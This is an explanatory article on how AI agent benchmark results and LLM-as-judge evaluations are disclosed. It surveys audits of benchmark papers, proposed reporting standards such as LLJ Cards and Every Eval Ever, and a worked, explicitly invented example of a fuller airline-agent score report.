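AWS says it keeps the built-in evaluators fixed for consistency, reliability and ease of use. Customers can start without choosing a model or writing a prompt, and no team can make its agent look better by switching to a more lenient judge. A vendor can also test one judge far more thoroughly than most customers could. Databricks, for example, compares its judges with human raters on academic and proprietary data, and tracks kappa, accuracy, false positives and false negatives. But when AWS customers supply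 their own model to a derived evaluator, AWS doesn't check how well that model works with the metric.

Leaving the choice of judge model to customers also has drawbacks. Two companies that both report 80% from Microsoft's intent evaluator may have used judges of very different strictness. Solace's ready-made LLM judges run on the customer's general model until someone selects another, so a company that replaces its general model may also change its judge unintentionally.

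A vendor can change a judge that its customers can't, so even if every AWS customer gets the same treatment at any given moment, one customer's scores from March and September may come from different judges. To compare scores over time, customers need the judge's version number recorded with each score and, ideally, the option to keep using that version for a while. A vendor could offer both and still improve its judges and keep its prompts private, because even an opaque version number would show customers when the judge changed, so they can break their trend lines there.

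Other products show that this is practical. Google lets customers lock a metric to one version. Solace's decision-model evaluators record each score with the model's answer, its confidence and the model version that the provider actually served. If the same evaluator passes a request in March and fails it in September, the customer can check whether the version changed.

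## What published evaluations disclose, and proposed reporting standards

Published results often omit far more than the judge model's version number. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold's version label had since changed. After spending an afternoon on the two reports, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

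### Twelve benchmark papers scored on five fields

That afternoon led to a small audit of twelve well-known benchmark papers. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and WebArena, and four introduced older tests with fixed questions, such as MMLU. The auditor read each paper along with its public code repository and gave it 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) on five fields:

- Benchmark identity covers the version, the subset of tasks and the version of the grader.
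- Harness specification covers the scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and software environment.
- Inference settings cover the model, how it sampled its output, the date of the run and the rule for combining several tries.
- Cost covers tokens, tool calls, time and dollars.
- Failure breakdown means named types of failure, with a count for each and a link to the tasks where they occurred.

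A paper's overall score is the plain average of the fields that apply to it:

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Cost is the weakest field, and none of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models well enough to earn even half a point. Later work shows that such reporting is feasible. HAL lists a price for every agent, although some of its prices were double the true cost. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* describes a benchmark that measures how much work an agent needs to reach an answer.

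No agent paper scored above 0.5 on the harness field, mainly because none gave a digest for its software environment. A digest is a fingerprint calculated from the environment's contents, so it changes if they change. Several papers instead gave a tag, which is a label that maintainers can later attach to different contents.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that the harness field, which the older benchmarks don't have, lowers the agent average. But in their own scores, harness gets 0.44 and the other four fields average 0.36, so including it raises the agent average to 0.38. The gap between the agent papers and the older benchmarks comes from cost, benchmark identity and failure breakdown.

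AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70. It has a table that divides the outcomes in each of its eight environments into types, such as running out of context or replying in an invalid format. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. The SWE-bench paper predates most of the scaffolds now used with the benchmark, so its score is weak evidence of how teams report SWE-bench results today.

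A single auditor scored every paper once, and some of the scores are hard to reconcile. The audit's written rules give a paper full marks for inference settings if it names the sampling method and the number of tries per task. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both do this, and both omit the software that ran the open models, yet SWE-bench got 0.5 and AgentBench got 1. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor could change two or three scores. Three half-point changes would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap between the two groups would remain, but the order of individual papers could change.

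The audit also covers little of what a reader needs to know about an LLM judge. It has a field for the grader's version but none for the judge's prompt, pass mark or agreement with people. A paper could therefore score well on all five fields and still leave most of the grading unexplained.

### A survey of about 100,000 results

In a much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined results instead of papers. They collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each combination came with the basic settings needed to rerun it.

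At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. Temperature was missing for 93.9% and maximum output length for 95.6%. For agents, the survey also checked for the evaluation plan (the sequence of steps in the test setup) and the limits on time, messages or tokens. Both were missing from every agent result.

These figures measure what reached the researchers' database, which may be less than what evaluators published. Some agent papers do state their limits; AgentBench gives the maximum number of turns for each environment. A gap of exactly 100% is probably due partly to what the import software missed.

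The same problem affects the survey's documentation figure. The median benchmark had entries for only three (10.7%) of the 28 fields that Reuel and colleagues consider useful. But most of those fields come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description there. The median benchmark therefore probably scored low because nobody had yet added it to that collection. The field for whether a benchmark is still in use was empty for every benchmark because it relies on developers to fill it in voluntarily.

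A more informative comparison uses the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which the database held results from both the model's developer and an independent evaluator. The independent results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' results included none. Independent evaluators may be more likely to use standard software that logs settings automatically, while developers' figures often come from a table in a document, which could explain part of the difference.

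Independent results are also rare. Scores for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs came from only one party. The developer is the only source of results for 15.1% of agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% of safety benchmarks, so readers of agent scores are more likely to depend on the developer's word.

In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Some of these differences could be due to chance, which the threshold makes no allowance for. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, for example, a difference of 5 points would be unremarkable. The survey therefore does not show how many of the differences come from undisclosed settings.

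### Agent scores in model releases

In *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, a set of conference slides from 2026, Chlebus counts the benchmarks reported in seven model releases. The counts range from 15 for Gemma 4-31B and Kimi K2.5 to 82 for Qwen 3.5-122B. Chlebus says developers rarely share the prompts, scaffolds, scoring rules and settings behind their scores. To interpret a SWE-bench Verified score, for example, a reader would need to know which scaffold the developer used, whether the model ran all 500 tasks, and whether its reasoning mode was on. Chlebus doesn't count how often each detail is missing and also promotes an evaluation tool, but the claim fits the lack of settings in the developers' results that Reuel and colleagues collected.

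A release that gives only a model's name and a percentage omits the scaffold and the hosting service, both of which can change the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that scaffolds have a huge effect on agent benchmarks, especially for weaker models. It also reports that bugs and instability in hosting services are the largest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models.

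Scores for the same model have differed widely even on tests much simpler than agent tasks. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's LLaMA 65B received scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because evaluators used different evaluation software. Agent evaluations can differ in more ways, since the tools, the step limit and the test environment also affect the result.

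### What the proposed standards ask for

Several groups have proposed standards to fill these gaps. The standards differ most in what they cover. Some cover how to document the judge model, some how to test its accuracy, and others how to record the evaluation run.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), where "LLJ" is short for "LLM as judge", contains the most detailed questions about the judge. Its five cards contain 45 questions on the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the trial phase, the final judging setup, and the evidence that the judge works.

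The card on the judging setup covers the judge model's version, size and settings, the date of access, the full prompt, how the final score is computed, and whether a proprietary judge comes with an open alternative. Other cards cover which models and prompts the developers tried and rejected, and when they plan to re-evaluate or retire the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues justify this level of detail by noting that earlier studies often named their judge only as "ChatGPT", without a version.

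The framework is weak for agents because it has no question about an agent's scaffold, its tools or any shortening of its trajectory. Chehbouni and colleagues developed it from text summarisation, safety training and data labelling, and warn that it may not carry over to every other use. Some of its questions, such as whose values the evaluation criteria embed, are also so open that one sentence would count as an answer.

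Lyu and Thompson end their study of workplace judges with a six-item list, mostly about the judge's accuracy. They recommend that evaluators decide in advance what the scores are for, such as accepting single responses or comparing systems. Evaluators should then report how far the judge's average score is from the human average, what share of responses would pass at several thresholds, and how reliable the human ratings are. They should also run a final check on data not used to choose the judge.

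Another item is how often the judge gives the two members of a pair different scores. One of Lyu and Thompson's 33 judges, based on Llama-3.3-70B, gave equal scores to 95% of the pairs. On the rest, it agreed with workers 63% of the time, about the same as the typical judge. Counting each tie as half a success lowers its accuracy to 51%, close to chance.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google advises developers to run the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores vary. Google also advises them to compare the judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts, using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa. Finally, it recommends giving each criterion its own judge and running at least two different models on the same output. Google suggests that disagreement between the models can reveal a deteriorating evaluation without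 immediate human review. This works only for faults that the models don't share.

Every Eval Ever is a shared file format and public database for evaluation results. Each record lists who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, how they accessed it, which settings they used and what the score means. An optional second file can hold the individual runs, including an agent's tool calls. By May 2026, contributors had added more than 200,000 results.

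The format accepts incomplete records so that it can include older results. In version 0.2.0, a record must give the score and specify whether a higher or lower value is better. Details of an LLM judge are optional, but a contributor who includes them must name the judge model and supply the prompt, and can also state how several judges' verdicts were combined. The format has no dedicated field for a pass mark. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* of version 0.2.2 includes a comment that the format has no way to mark a score as a total for a whole set of benchmarks. Without one, software could treat a total as the score on a single benchmark.

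Evaluation Cards presents these records to readers. It traces each score through up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index, the benchmark, the subset of tasks and the metric. For instance, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced problems of MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis. The cards also list missing settings in plain language, but they don't grade the evaluation. Reuel and colleagues compare their system with earlier proposals, including STREAM, which they classify as covering part of what a report should contain but offering no format for data on runs.

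The broadest guidance comes from governments. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that covers language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to document the metric and the rule for combining several attempts, check the judge model against human judgments on a representative sample, and report the uncertainty of the results. It also advises them to keep logs of the tested model and the judge, together with the code version and scoring settings.

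Much of the NAAIMES advice is about keeping records, which readers may never see. It also warns that evaluators who decide to automate grading may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. For example, an airline might check whether its agent's reply mentions a refund because that is easier to automate than checking whether the customer got the right amount.

This table compares what the standards require on the four choices that determine a score:

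| Standard | Metric | Judge | Pass criterion | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLJ Cards, by Chehbouni and colleagues | Criteria, definitions and how they were validated | Version, access date, settings, full prompt | Only as part of how the score is computed | How the final score is computed |
| Six-item list, by Lyu and Thompson | The decision the score is for | Bias, spread of scores, ties | Pass rate at several thresholds | Uncertainty at the level of the reported result |
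| Google's audit, reported by Lagonsin | One criterion per judge | Repeatability, agreement beyond chance, at least two models | Not mentioned | Consensus between models |
| Best-practice document, by NAAIMES | Metric and the ability it should measure | Check against people, saved logs | Saved scoring settings | Rule for combining tries |
| Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues | Score type, range and direction | Optional, but with model and prompt if included | No dedicated field | Optional rule for combining judges |
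| Audit template, by Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Name, value and tries per task | Grader version | Whether partial credit counts | Rule for combining tries |

None of the six proposed standards covers an agent's score completely. The audit template describes the agent's scaffold best but has almost nothing on the judge, while LLJ Cards covers the judge well but has almost nothing on the scaffold. Only Lyu and Thompson ask for the pass rate at several thresholds, but their list doesn't require evaluators to name the judge model. To explain an agent's score fully, an evaluator has to combine at least three of the standards.

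### Is any of this binding?

None of these standards is binding. LLJ Cards, the six-item list and the audit template are researchers' proposals, and Google's audit is a company's advice. Every Eval Ever is already in use, but contributing is voluntary. NIST also describes its guidance as voluntary. It published the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The NAAIMES document from July still linked to the draft.

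The European Union has the closest thing to a disclosure requirement. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act itself mandates reproducible risk assessments, according to Batzner and colleagues. These rules address the risks of AI models, so they would rarely apply to a company that advertises how many bookings its support agent completes. Requiring a company to show that an evaluation is reproducible also differs from requiring it to publish the judge's prompt or pass mark.

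### The same score, reported twice

Suppose a company announces that its new airline agent "completes 78% of customer requests". The middle column below shows everything in the announcement, and the right column shows a report that follows the combined standards. All figures are invented.

| | Usual announcement | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | "Customer requests" | Version 1.3, all 250 tasks |
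| Agent | Product name | Dated model release and host, scaffold version, limit of 40 steps, environment digest |
| Metric | "Completes 78%" | Share of tasks passed in a single try |
| Judge | | Dated model release, temperature 0, full prompt attached |
| Pass mark | | 4 out of 5 (the pass rate would be 90% at 3 and 40% at 5) |
| Runs without a verdict | | 5, counted as failures |
| Check against people | | 100 random runs: 66 shared passes, 12 false passes, 4 false fails, 18 shared fails |
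| Reliability of the labels | | Two raters agreed on 91 of the 100 runs before discussion |
| Data for tuning the judge | | 60 runs on tasks outside the benchmark |
| Corrected success rate | | 70%, plus or minus 8 points |
| Failed runs | | 26 wrong bookings, 15 policy violations, 9 timeouts, 5 without a verdict |
| Cost of the agent | | $0.63 per run |
| Second judge | | An open model passes 74% |

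The most important finding in the fuller report is that the agent completes about 70% of requests, not 78%. The judge passed 12 of the 30 runs that people called failures and failed only 4 of the 70 that they called successes, so it overcounted by 8 points. A rival that advertised 74% with an accurate judge would probably be the better choice, even though its advertised score is lower.

The pass rate also depends heavily on the pass mark. Since 78% of runs scored at least 4 and 40% scored 5, almost half of the passing runs scored exactly 4, the minimum needed to pass. If the company switched to a slightly stricter judge, the pass rate could fall sharply even if the agent stayed the same. A buyer who saw this would ask for both versions of the judge to grade the same runs before comparing this score with next year's.

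The remaining rows have more practical uses. At $0.63 per run and a 70% success rate, each completed request costs $0.90 before any human review. An airline can see from the separate count of policy violations that it has 15 cases to read before launch, which it couldn't learn from the total of 55 failures. It can also see that a rival's score isn't directly comparable if that score comes from version 1.2 of the benchmark or from runs with a limit of 80 steps.

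Even the fuller report doesn't show whether the tasks resemble the requests that another airline's customers make, or whether the raters noticed every mistake. Readers also have to trust the company's counts, because they can't check them without access to the runs.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

The most common objection to publishing tasks is that they end up in training data. A model may then score well because it remembers the answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators can respond by keeping some tasks private. NIST went further in July 2026 by launching an evaluation program that uses test data the models have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The program will start with models that process images and text.

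The need for secrecy may justify withholding tasks, answer keys and trajectories, but hardly anything else. No row in the fuller report contains a task, so the company could keep all 250 tasks secret and still publish the pass mark, the judge model, the number of tries and the four counts.

Outsiders cannot check the answer keys of a benchmark whose tasks are secret. Evaluators can partly solve this by publishing the tasks, keys and saved runs once they stop using the benchmark. If they also publish a cryptographic hash of the files at the start, readers can later confirm that nobody changed them. However, if the answer keys were wrong, customers would learn this only after relying on the scores for years.

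A second objection is that developers can tune an agent to satisfy a published judge prompt without making it any better at the task. An evaluator concerned about this can withhold the prompt and publish its digest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a digest in place of an agent's system prompt, and the same method would work for a judge. Readers couldn't examine the prompt, but they would know whether two scores came from the same one.

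The owners of proprietary judge models can update or withdraw them. Once the original judge is gone, no one can repeat the grading, even with a complete report. Chehbouni and colleagues therefore ask evaluators who use a proprietary judge whether they also offer an open alternative. If a judge's weights, the numbers that make up the model, are available for download, anyone can keep a copy and run it years later.

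An open judge probably won't reproduce the original score, however, because even two strong judges can differ widely on the same runs, as they did in *SkillForgeBench*. The two judges therefore need to grade the same runs while both are available, as in the last row of the invented report. If a rerun with the open judge years later gives 74% again, the runs and the procedure are intact, and the four-point gap to the original judge is already known. Outsiders can also use saved verdicts to recalculate the pass rate and its aggregation once the original judge is no longer available.

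The last objection is that documentation takes time. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists burden evaluators, duplicate work and have never become widespread. Moghadasi and Ghaderi are more hopeful because machine-learning conferences have successfully introduced reporting checklists, though slowly.

Both groups favour having software create the record. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions for two open-source agent tools, about 30 lines of code each, that save the settings at the end of every run. After that, each further record takes almost no effort. Their validation program detects a missing field or text in place of a number, but it would accept implausible values, such as a temperature of 999.

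The most valuable rows of the report have to come from people. If a rater needs five minutes per run, two raters labeling the same 100 runs need about 17 hours in total. A small team may not have time for that with every update of its agent. NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. The invented report suggests they could start with the pass mark, the number of tries and the judge's version. These take a minute to write down, so a shortage of time doesn't explain their absence.

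### Does disclosure lead to better evaluations?

There is no direct evidence yet that these standards improve evaluations. The proposals include no comparison of teams that follow a standard with teams that don't, or of the same team's work before and after adopting one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that their score measures disclosure, not quality, so a careful study that omits details can score 0.20 while a badly designed one scores 1.

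Reuel and colleagues come closest to a test by interviewing 12 people who work with evaluations. Participants generally liked Evaluation Cards, and one policy specialist was impressed by how much time the cards saved. This suggests that a standard format helps readers, but it doesn't show that the evaluations became more accurate.

There is better evidence that disclosure lets outsiders find errors. Liu found the ungraded runs and doubled costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard because Princeton had published its full logs. But the same case shows that openness doesn't prevent mistakes, since the faulty scores had been public along with the data that exposed them, and someone still had to recompute the scores to find the errors.

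Leaderboard operators could test whether disclosure makes results easier to reproduce by requiring a full record from a randomly chosen half of entrants. An independent team would then rerun every agent and compare the new scores with the published ones. Closer matches in the half that supplied full records would show that disclosure improves reproducibility. To find out whether it also makes results more accurate, the team would need human labels for runs from both halves.
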